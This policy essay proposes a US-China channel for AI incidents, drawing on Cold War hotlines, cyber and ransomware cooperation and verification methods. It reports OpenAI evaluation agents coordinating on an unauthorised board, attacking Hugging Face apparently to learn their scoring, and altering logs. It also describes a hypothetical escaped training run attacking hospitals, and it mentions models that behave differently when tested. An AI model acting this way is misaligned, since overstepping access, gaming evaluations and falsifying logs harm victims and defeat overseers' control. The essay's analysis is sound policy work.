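The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed both superpowers how slowly their messages travelled. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* recounts that the United States proposed direct links between major capitals that December. The two governments agreed on a teleprinter line the following June. Each promised to keep its end working and to ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of any message from the other leader. The agreement did not oblige either side to send a message. The September 2026 texts on AI are similar, with a promise of a channel but not of any particular warning.

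The duty to warn came eight years later, in the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The side that owned the weapon had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of war. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could ask for information, and both had to reduce the chance that the other would misinterpret their actions. They would use the hotline for urgent messages "in situations requiring prompt clarification", as FAS quotes the text.

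The word "unexplained" is the most useful part for an agreement on AI, because a government that had to establish the cause before sending a warning would usually send it too late.

The negotiators of the 1971 agreement were thinking mainly of their own countries' weapons. In June 1985, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a "common understanding" clarifying that they would also consult about nuclear incidents caused by third parties, such as terrorists (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*). Their reason, that a government may mistake a terrorist's attack for its rival's and strike back at the rival, also applies to AI.

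Two years later Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notifications below the level of the leaders. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that the staff contact each other every two hours to test the line and sometimes send messages unconnected with any treaty. They admit that it is hard to measure how much the centers have reduced the risk of war. But frequent use at least ensures that the equipment works and is staffed.

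Hotlines between the United States and China have worked poorly. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, write that American calls went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a collision between military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Calls on that line also require 48 hours' notice, which is far too long for a cyberattack. An AI channel therefore needs a rule that both governments must answer, and enough routine use that silence would be noticeable.

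### What to report, and how soon

Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have published the most detailed design for such a channel. They define an incident as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. They want the channel to cover stolen model weights, but their definition fits theft badly because a copy that nobody has used yet may not endanger anyone, so the protocol should list theft separately.

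Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about how serious an incident must be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

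A case from June 2026 falls between these thresholds. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Triolo's threshold would require an alert about a similar intrusion in China, while Chan's probably would not. Three alert levels would avoid having to choose between a low threshold, which produces many minor messages, and a high one, under which the two governments would first speak in the middle of a disaster.

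| Level | What would qualify | Deadline for the first message | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A near miss at home, or a new way round safeguards that criminals are using | The next monthly exchange | Technical staff |
| Alert | An agent or a criminal uses AI to break into a system in the other country, or someone steals weights above the capability threshold | 24 hours | Duty officers and their ministries |
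| Emergency | An AI attack endangers lives or disrupts hospitals, power or payments | 1 hour | Duty officers and the leaders' offices |

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Such an incident belongs at the Emergency level even if it has done no damage.

These deadlines start when a government learns of an incident, which may be long after the incident itself. The full delay is

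> time for the company to notice + time for it to tell its government + time for that government to tell the other

The attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, shows that identifying the attacker is likely to take the longest. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation with about 1,200 agents that it believed were isolated from one another. An investigation published in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report.

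OpenAI therefore needed a week after the attack ended to identify the source. If it had then taken the full 72 hours that the earlier clause on hosted models allows for reporting a customer's attack, and Washington had taken another 24 hours to pass the report on, a foreign victim's government would have heard 11 days after the attack ended. A faster hotline between the governments would have shortened that by at most one day.

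Two changes would help further. The victim's government should be able to ask questions before the company has noticed anything, as either side could under the 1971 agreement. The company's duty should cover its own agents as well as its customers, with a one-hour limit in an emergency.

### Neither government can pass on what it does not know

No federal law or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Some states have reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September does not require them to report to regulators and sets no deadlines. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report intrusions and other incidents, but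 it is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding.

Beijing has more power over its companies, but the expertise it needs is more spread out. Lee and Hedlin point out that several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and that many of the best technical specialists work in private institutes that have no right to inspect a company's records. China's existing reporting duty covers illegal use of public AI services, so it might not cover an accident during a company's internal training run, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

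Triolo thinks both governments would need domestic reporting systems before setting up the channel. Karson and Koh agree that poor information at home could cause confusion, but they would start on the channel now because those systems may take too long to complete. Their advice is better, provided that neither government treats the other's silence as reassurance. The victim usually notices an attack without the developer's help, and a question from Beijing would give American officials a reason to call a company that had no legal duty to report to them.

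Companies could also warn one another directly. In September, a source told Reuters that Washington had floated the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks (*US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). The laboratories' engineers would understand a warning sooner than most diplomats. But American agencies have accused several of the Chinese laboratories of copying American models, and a company's lawyers may advise it to tell a competitor nothing. Direct warnings would usefully supplement the official channel but could not replace it.

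### Who answers, and what the other side may do with the answer

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The department already hosts the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI has contacts at the main developers. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services. Each end would then have both the diplomatic expertise to judge how a message will sound and the technical expertise to understand it.

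Staffing this around the clock would be a burden for CAISI. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40. Keeping both an engineer and a diplomat on duty would take at least ten in each country, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

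Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. The two defence departments are building a separate line. Their working group on crisis communication first met on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Staff on the civilian and military channels should at least have each other's telephone numbers, since an intruder may move from a civilian network to a military one.

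The first message should give the recipient the information needed to stop the attack: when it began, which systems it has reached, which internet addresses and malicious files are involved, and which model the attacker seems to be using. The sender should also state what it does not know. The message does not need to include customers' names or private conversations, and it should never include model weights. Karson and Koh would also keep accusations and intelligence out of the channel.

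Sharing information about software flaws is more awkward, because the recipient may need it to repair a flaw but its intelligence service could use it to break into other computers. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and American agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use. The sender could warn the software's maker first and, until a repair is ready, give the other government only a temporary defence, such as a setting to switch off.

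The recipient should use the information in an alert only to stop the attack, warn other possible victims and repair the damage. It should not publish the alert without permission, cite it in a trade dispute or treat it as an admission of guilt. If American officials feared that an alert about a runaway model would end up in Chinese newspapers, they would probably not send one. The sender could not enforce these limits, but it could share less in future if the recipient broke them.

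### An attack on a Chinese hospital network

Suppose that at 2 a.m., 30 Chinese hospitals that share a network lose access to their patient records. Technicians find hundreds of automated sessions exploring the network and sharing their findings with one another. Much of the traffic comes from American cloud servers, and its style resembles the output of an American company's model. The intruders leave no ransom note, and some log entries contradict others because the intruders have altered them. The agents at Hugging Face also tried to alter logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

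These traces could have come from an American intelligence agency, a gang with stolen accounts that has not yet asked for money, or a company's test that has escaped its limits. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, warned that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

By 3 a.m. the Chinese duty officers send an Emergency message with the addresses, the times and copies of the malicious files. They ask whether an American company is operating the agents and whether it can stop them. They can ask this without accusing anyone. Their American counterparts acknowledge the message within 15 minutes and pass the details to developers and cloud companies, which search for the addresses in their billing and network records. Those records are harder for an agent to falsify than the logs on a machine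 it controls.

At 5.30 a company discovers that the agents belong to one of its own training runs. It could switch them off immediately, but announcing the time first would help. If Washington tells Beijing that the agents will stop at 5.40, and the traffic ends then, Beijing has some evidence that the company has found the right system and controls it. The delay should last only minutes, and the company should skip it if patients are in immediate danger.

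The stop does not prove that the attack was an accident, because an intelligence agency could also call off its agents. How much a reply should change Beijing's mind depends on how much likelier an innocent government is to send it. If *p* is the probability of a state attack before the reply, *g* the chance that a guilty government would send such a reply, and *i* the chance that an innocent one would, then

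> the probability of a state attack after the reply = pg ÷ (pg + (1 − p)i)

If Beijing starts at 20%, a bare denial leaves the figure there, because guilty and innocent governments are about equally likely to deny responsibility. But if 80% of innocent governments and only 30% of guilty ones would announce the stop in advance and hand over matching technical records, doing both lowers the probability to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the channel should carry evidence that is hard to fake, and not just assurances.

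If the company instead finds accounts belonging to criminals, it can close them at an announced time. If the criminals then switch to an open-weight model on their own computers, Washington can offer only information and a police investigation. The American side may also find nothing, and it should say so by an agreed hour, because Beijing could easily take a long silence as a sign of guilt.

Karson and Koh would handle attacks that are clearly the work of a state through other channels. That is sensible, but at 3 a.m. nobody would know who had attacked the hospitals. The AI channel should therefore cover every unexplained attack, and the case should pass to diplomats once there is good evidence that a state was involved. If American agents had attacked the hospitals on government orders, the US government would probably lie about it over the channel.

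Beijing might also be tempted to break into the American servers and stop the attack itself. The servers' owner would then see a Chinese state intrusion, perhaps without knowing about the hospitals, and the two countries would have a second incident to explain. To apply the 1971 duty to avoid misinterpretation here, each side could promise to tell the other before acting against computers on the other's territory.

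The same procedure has to work in the other direction. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. An American hospital could well be the next victim, with a Chinese open-weight model as the tool. A clause for both cases could read:

> Each party notifies the other within one hour of learning of an AI incident that endangers life or essential services in the other's territory, whether or not the cause is known. Either party may ask about such an incident, and the other acknowledges the question within 15 minutes. A party whose company operates the system makes every effort to stop the incident. The recipient uses the information only to stop the incident, warn possible victims and repair the damage. A notification is not an admission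 of responsibility.

### The hacking promise of 2015

Once the hospitals are working again, somebody has to find any attackers. The two governments tried cooperating on this in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. They also promised to respond to each other's requests about malicious cyber activity and to investigate cybercrime from their own territory. Ministers would meet twice a year, with a hotline for requests that got stuck.

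Hacking declined for a time. The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that breaches by groups it believed were based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall began in 2014, more than a year before the agreement. By then the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for commercial hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them. Washington also threatened sanctions in the weeks before the 2015 summit. FireEye could count only the breaches it detected, so some of the decline may have been hackers getting better at hiding. The agreement probably contributed to the decline, but nobody can say how much.

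By November 2018 a senior NSA official was saying China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. Relations had deteriorated over trade, and the ministerial meetings had stopped. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". A government could admit an intrusion and still deny it was for commercial gain. A ban on specific acts, such as disabling a hospital's computers, would at least avoid disputes about intent.

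In December 2015, as part of the agreement's police cooperation, Beijing said it had arrested criminals for stealing personnel records from the US government, including data on some 22 million people. American officials had suspected a Chinese intelligence operation. Beijing may have caught the right people, or it may have offered up some criminals to protect its spies. Outsiders could not tell which, and any arrest that follows an AI attack could raise the same doubt.

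### The Russian ransomware arrests

In May 2021 a ransomware attack by a Russian-speaking gang shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. President Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva the next month and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. The two governments began expert talks, and American officials passed on information about particular criminals.

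On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's security service, announced that, at Washington's request, it had raided 25 addresses and detained 14 members of the gang REvil. A US official said that one of them was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. This is good evidence that a rival can arrest hackers quickly if it knows who they are and wants to. Russia's motives were less clear. Its troops were already massing near Ukraine, and it may have wanted something to offer Washington.

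Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and in April a Russian official said that the United States had closed the channel. Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the men, mainly for offences involving stolen payment cards, not for attacks on American companies. By the summer of 2025, four of them had been freed because they had already served their time.

The arrests' effect on ransomware as a whole is hard to see. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid gangs $983 million in 2021, $567 million in 2022 and $1.1 billion in 2023. The arrests may have contributed to the 2022 dip, but so may the war, which disrupted gangs in both Russia and Ukraine, and the FBI, which had secretly entered the network of Hive, another large gang, and was giving victims the keys to unlock their files. REvil was already weak when the FSB acted, because the United States and its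 partners had hacked its servers and forced it offline in October 2021.

The talks produced arrests that Washington could not have made itself, but they lapsed after about seven months for reasons unrelated to cybercrime. American and Chinese police should therefore agree to preserve evidence early, so that investigators can still pursue a case after a break in relations. A company might delete the attacker's records after 30 days, and a diplomatic quarrel can easily last longer.

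### Fentanyl and its ingredients

U.S.-Chinese cooperation on fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, has lasted longer. Chinese law used to list banned substances one by one, so suppliers evaded controls by slightly changing the drug's molecule. In May 2019, after Xi made a promise to Trump, China began controlling all fentanyl-related substances as a class.

After the change in the law, direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell to almost nothing. But Chinese suppliers began selling the drug's chemical ingredients, called precursors, to Mexican cartels, which made the fentanyl themselves. Many precursors have legitimate uses, so they are harder to ban. American deaths from synthetic opioids other than methadone, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 71,000 in 2021.

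In August 2022 China suspended its cooperation with the United States against illegal drugs to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The two presidents restarted it in November 2023, and in September 2024 China brought three more fentanyl precursors under control. American fentanyl deaths fell by more than a third in 2024. Some researchers think a shortage of ingredients contributed, while others give more credit to overdose medicine and a shrinking number of users.

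The work has continued through 2026, and after the Shenzhen meeting the Chinese side promised closer cooperation on both drugs and AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The work has probably lasted because both sides benefit. Washington wants fewer deaths, and Beijing has been able to use its help in bargaining over tariffs and other disputes. That also makes the cooperation vulnerable, because Beijing can withdraw its help to apply pressure.

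Attackers who use AI could adapt as the fentanyl suppliers did. If companies closed criminals' accounts on hosted models, sellers could offer open-weight models retrained for hacking, or software that turns an ordinary model into an attacking agent. An agreement that listed particular models would soon be as outdated as the old list of molecules. It should instead cover knowingly supplying any AI tool for a computer break-in or a weapons project. Requiring proof of knowledge would protect developers whose general-purpose tools are misused, but it would also make convictions harder.

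### A clause on joint action

The United States and China have no extradition treaty, so an American court is unlikely to try a hacker who stays in China. They do have an agreement on mutual legal assistance, in force since 2001, under which each can ask the other for evidence. Either may refuse for political or security reasons. A protocol could build on this without requiring anyone to hand over a suspect:

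> When a party receives a credible report that a non-state actor in its territory has used AI to break into computer systems in the other's territory, or to make or try to make biological or chemical weapons, it orders the relevant companies to preserve their records within 24 hours and opens an investigation. It does the same when the report concerns someone who knowingly supplies the AI tools. Within 30 days it tells the other party what it has done, or why it has refused. It releases names and private messages only under the agreement on legal assistance.

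Suppose the culprits in the hospital case are a gang in Ohio. Beijing would send the addresses and times, the FBI would have the cloud company keep its records, and American prosecutors could charge the gang under American law. If the gang were in Guangdong and the hospitals in Ohio, Chinese police would do the same. Because a government could report hacking as a pretext for finding a dissident, neither would have to send the other the suspects' conversations before a legal review.

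The 24-hour order is the part most worth defending in negotiations. It costs the companies little and reveals nothing to the other government, and investigators can still use the records if the two countries stop talking for a year. The duty to investigate is weaker, because a government can meet it with a slow inquiry that finds nobody. But the duty does set a date when the other side can ask for an answer, which American officials often lacked when they raised the problem of Russian ransomware gangs before 2021.

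## How binding to make it, and how each side could check the other

If a government ignored the 30-day deadline for answering a report about a hacker, the other government could call this unlawful if the deadline were in a treaty, but could only complain if it were in a joint statement. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is weaker than a treaty or a joint statement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

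A written protocol could be an exchange of technical practices, a set of parallel commitments, a list of red lines with a crisis mechanism, or a binding agreement. American experts disagree about which the two governments should attempt.

### From comparing notes to signing a treaty

MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions. The talks would be limited to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The governments might agree on red lines once they trusted each other more, but MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the talks to aim at a treaty "or even shared norms".

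Such an exchange could start at the next meeting, because neither government would have to do much. But a government could learn an excellent way to test models and never require a company to use it.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, hopes for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He suggests that experts compare ways to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. This would matter for a protocol on non-state actors, since a model could go on general sale with an ability that testing had missed.

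MacCarthy and Schonander also borrow Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each government takes the steps it thinks right, whatever the other does. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated when and where to announce it, but each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control. If one government broke such a commitment, the other would still have a reason to keep its own.

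Parallel commitments work only for steps worth taking alone. An American company that shuts out an extortion gang protects people whether or not Chinese companies do the same. But in the earlier worked example, delaying open-weight releases gained five to eight months if both countries did it and nothing if only the United States did, because the Chinese models would arrive on time. Washington would therefore have little reason to delay unless Beijing did too. Parallel commitments suit most of the protocol, but the clause on open weights needs the kind of bargain that MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of the talks.

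Paul Triolo doesn't expect arms control either, but he thinks the two governments could set up a "crisis management mechanism" and agree on red lines. He is more specific than the others about what this protocol would cover, and his list includes model theft and the use of AI by non-state actors. A red line would be an event that both governments agreed in advance to treat as unacceptable, and the mechanism would determine how they responded if it happened.

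In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was too much to hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed to create an incident channel, which is part of what Triolo wanted, but they announced no red lines. The channel's status was unclear in early December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. A channel can also fail after it opens. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and UA.News reports that contacts remained limited even after the two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023. A promise to keep the AI channel open during political disputes would be one of the most useful things to make binding.

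Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would go further. He wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and thinks they would not prevent cooperation on safety. Some evidence supports this. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and the presidents discussed AI anyway. But accepting limits on AI is much harder than talking about it, and Beijing would have to accept them from a government that openly wanted to keep Chinese developers behind.

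The most demanding proposal, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not exist.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the same event as Sheehan whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI. "The short answer is no", he said, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. The political climate in both countries is also unfavorable. Trump opposes "globalist regulation", and Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount".

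These are good arguments against limiting what companies may develop, but they are much weaker against a duty to check customers, guard weights and investigate gangs, which would hardly slow a developer down. A duty to test models before release falls in between. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

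### What each form needs in domestic law

Exchanging practices requires no new statute, but the participants need permission to talk. An American company that shared unpublished technical details with Chinese engineers might need an export licence, and Chinese experts have to obey China's state-secrets rules. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing" about incidents, based partly on public information, which would avoid most of these problems.

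The two governments could easily announce parallel commitments, but to keep them, each needs power over its own companies. President Trump's June order relies on companies to volunteer. His administration could use export controls, as it did against Fable, or the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to make developers report large training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a law passed by Congress would be harder to undo. In China, the Cyberspace Administration already registers public AI services, and Beijing could extend that system by regulation to models that companies sell privately or only abroad. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, although the government said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

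Red lines with a crisis mechanism would also require companies to report incidents. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants mandatory reporting and wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

A US president can make a binding executive agreement without the Senate's approval, whereas a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents was an executive agreement and took effect the day it was signed. In China, the State Council can approve many agreements, but the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify any that conflict with existing law.

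Under either kind of American agreement, officials would normally still need a statute to punish a company for careless customer checks. A joint statement backed by domestic laws would therefore do more against criminals than a treaty without such laws.

### What there is to check

Checking a ban on training a model requires different evidence from checking a duty to police one's own companies and criminals. One secret training run is enough to break a ban, but it needs thousands of chips in buildings that inspectors could visit. A government can police its companies well and still have hackers, so neither an attack from Guangdong nor a year without attacks would prove whether Beijing had kept its promise. The other government would have to look at the rules, whether companies follow them, and what officials do when companies or criminals break them.

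The motives for cheating also differ. A government could gain an advantage over its rival by secretly training a forbidden model, whereas one that neglected its policing would probably do so to spare a favoured company or because a gang's victims were all abroad.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways to check where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether a model evaluation is genuine. They assumed that any cheater would be a well-resourced state and left less capable adversaries for future research, so their survey covers only part of what a protocol on criminals would need.

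| What a government wants to detect | Methods that could help | How well they would work |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Counting chips, checking records of their use, limiting connections between them | Well with inspectors on site; most remote methods need years of research |
| Lax customer checks | Test purchases, audits, whistleblowers | Well, if the company cannot recognise the test buyers |
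| A concealed theft of weights | Monitoring of data leaving the servers, interviews, whistleblowers | Poorly |
| A tolerated gang | Records of how the police answered each report | Poorly in one case, better over many |

#### A large training run

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, and they could start immediately if governments let them in. Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, because a quick answer cannot have come from far away:

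> greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal travels about 200,000 km a second through optical fibre, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips have been doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre registers its work and the inspectors repeat some of it in a facility that both sides trust. They then check whether the remaining time would have been enough for a forbidden run:

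> unverified chip-hours = chips × hours − verified chip-hours

Suppose 10,000 H100 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can verify 90% of those chip-hours. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the unverified 720,000 chip-hours allow about 10²⁴ operations. That is just over the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues but only about 1% of the 10²⁶ threshold in China's draft export rules. Inspectors would therefore have to verify a much larger share of chip-hours to enforce a low limit than a high one.

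A simpler method is to connect chips in groups of, say, 128 and slow the links between groups. Chips have to exchange huge amounts of data during training, but a text answer is small, so the data centre could still serve customers. But developers are getting better at spreading training over several sites, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres.

None of this would help much against criminals, because a company can obey every limit on training and still sell its model to someone paying with a stolen card.

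#### Customers, thefts and gangs

Test purchases are a better way to check a company's customer controls. If a share *q* of false buyers would normally get an account, then

> the chance that all of *n* false buyers fail = (1 − q)ⁿ

If one in 20 false buyers got through (*q* = 5%), there would be only about a 5% chance that all 60 would fail, so 60 failures would be good evidence that the true rate is lower. Foreign officials may be unable to pose as Chinese customers, who have to give a local phone or identity number. Chinese officials could instead make the purchases while the Americans chose the company and the week, and the two sides could reverse these roles in the United States.

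Theft is the hardest failure to detect. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring the centre closely. That makes theft less likely, but a company that wanted to hide a theft would control most of the records. Its government might want to hide it too, since the rival's intelligence service would learn from an admission that a copy was in circulation and perhaps for sale.

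Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower programmes would be effective for checking many kinds of claim. But an employee who told a foreign government that her company's weights had been stolen might go to prison. If she told her own government instead, the other side would still depend on that government's honesty. An auditor whom both governments accepted could receive such reports, but only if both promised not to prosecute the people who made them.

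A government would have to look for a pattern to detect a gang that the other government tolerates. Suppose Chinese police acted on 40 of 50 well-documented reports from Chinese victims but only 2 of 50 from American victims. Weaker evidence from abroad could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. If each side published how many reports it received, how many records it preserved and how many suspects it charged, the other could at least ask about such a gap.

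#### The open-weight clause is the easiest to check

Scher and Thiergart want to verify three things. The most important here is that evaluations are authentic, because a company could test a harmless version of a model and release a different one. For hosted models, they propose using secure areas on chips, which would run only code that both sides have approved and would reveal neither the model's weights nor the test. They doubt that existing chips could resist a determined state.

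The clause on open-weight models is the hardest to negotiate but the easiest to verify. Before publication, the developer could register a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights file. Anyone could later download the model and check that its fingerprint matched. The other government could also run its own tests on the model, and it would notice at once if a developer published during the 90-day delay.

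### Who could sit opposite whom

A government can check whether the other is keeping a promise only if it has people who understand models and others who can act on their findings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a single body that can do both.

In the United States, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but all its arrangements with developers are voluntary and it cannot stop a release. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while the administration carried out the new executive order. The NSA has more authority and considerable expertise, but Chinese officials are unlikely to want to discuss their models' weaknesses with an American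 spy agency.

Beijing has a version of the same problem. The Cyberspace Administration can keep an AI service off the market, but its main concern is online content. The foreign ministry represents China in talks about AI but cannot direct the powerful agencies at home. China's closest counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions rather than an agency. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do. One that does, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner.

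The table gives one way to match the two sides.

| Task | United States | China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political decisions | Treasury Secretary Bessent | Vice premier He Lifeng | Both also run the trade talks |
| Testing models | CAISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member | Neither can order a company to hold back a model |
| Rules for companies | Commerce Department | Cyberspace Administration | One relies mainly on export controls, the other on content rules |
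| Criminal cases | FBI | Ministry of Public Security | Police could misuse a case to pursue dissidents |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry | Neither controls the technical experts |

Each government would have to send both technical experts and officials with authority to the same meetings. MacCarthy and Schonander think the Geneva talks of 2024 went badly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials, so the discussion drifted into trade. Asia Society describes the American team as diplomats and White House staff and thinks both sides lacked expertise. The two accounts conflict about who the Americans sent, but both support sending experts and officials together.

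The present arrangement gives the trade negotiators control. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News reported that the two sides were using the same mechanism to prepare a second round for 27 November. Unlike CAISI and CnAISDA, Bessent and He can get a decision from their presidents. But under this arrangement, a tariff dispute could stop work on stolen weights. Holding technical meetings on fixed dates, regardless of how the trade talks were going, would reduce that risk.

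### What each side might give away

Neither government could show the other a classified test without revealing what it knows about attack and defence. Access to models is also sensitive. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without using it, but Asia Society notes that Washington can easily take this as a demand for American technology.

Alerts carry a similar risk. If Washington reports an intrusion three days after it began, Beijing learns roughly how long American defenders take to notice one. If Chinese spies broke into five networks and the alert mentions two, they learn that the other three break-ins may have gone unnoticed. Even if a rule allows the recipient to use an alert only to stop the attack, its intelligence officers will still know what the alert revealed. The sender can limit the damage by leaving out how and when it discovered the intrusion.

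One reply is that governments can share their testing methods without sharing their test questions. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, have tested models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. They also built a filter that recognises dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are learning the method through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. American and Chinese experts could compare how many attempts they give a model, which tools it may use and how they score the result. Each side could then apply the method to its own secret questions.

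The reply works well for planning and scoring a test, but less well for the techniques testers use to get past a model's refusals, because an attacker could use the same techniques. The nuclear example also involves American developers, who are much more comfortable partners than a rival government. The two sides could start with published techniques and agree to disclose a new one only after companies have had time to fix the weakness it exploits.

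Asia Society suggests that nuclear and biological misuse may be easier to discuss than hacking. Neither government wants the capacity for nuclear or biological attacks to spread, while American concern about Chinese cyber operations and the copying of American models makes hacking especially sensitive. Starting with nuclear and biological misuse may be easier diplomatically, but most documented criminal use of AI so far has been in cyberattacks. If the two governments began with biology because it was easier, they would still need to set a date for taking up cybercrime.

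### Promises that nobody can verify

The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme is a good reason to distrust a promise that nobody can check. But such a promise can still be worth exchanging if a government loses little by keeping its word when the other side doesn't. Let *q* be the chance that the other side keeps its promise, *B* the benefit if it does, and *L* the loss from keeping one's own promise if it does not. The exchange is worthwhile if

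> qB > (1 − q)L, or q > L ÷ (B + L)

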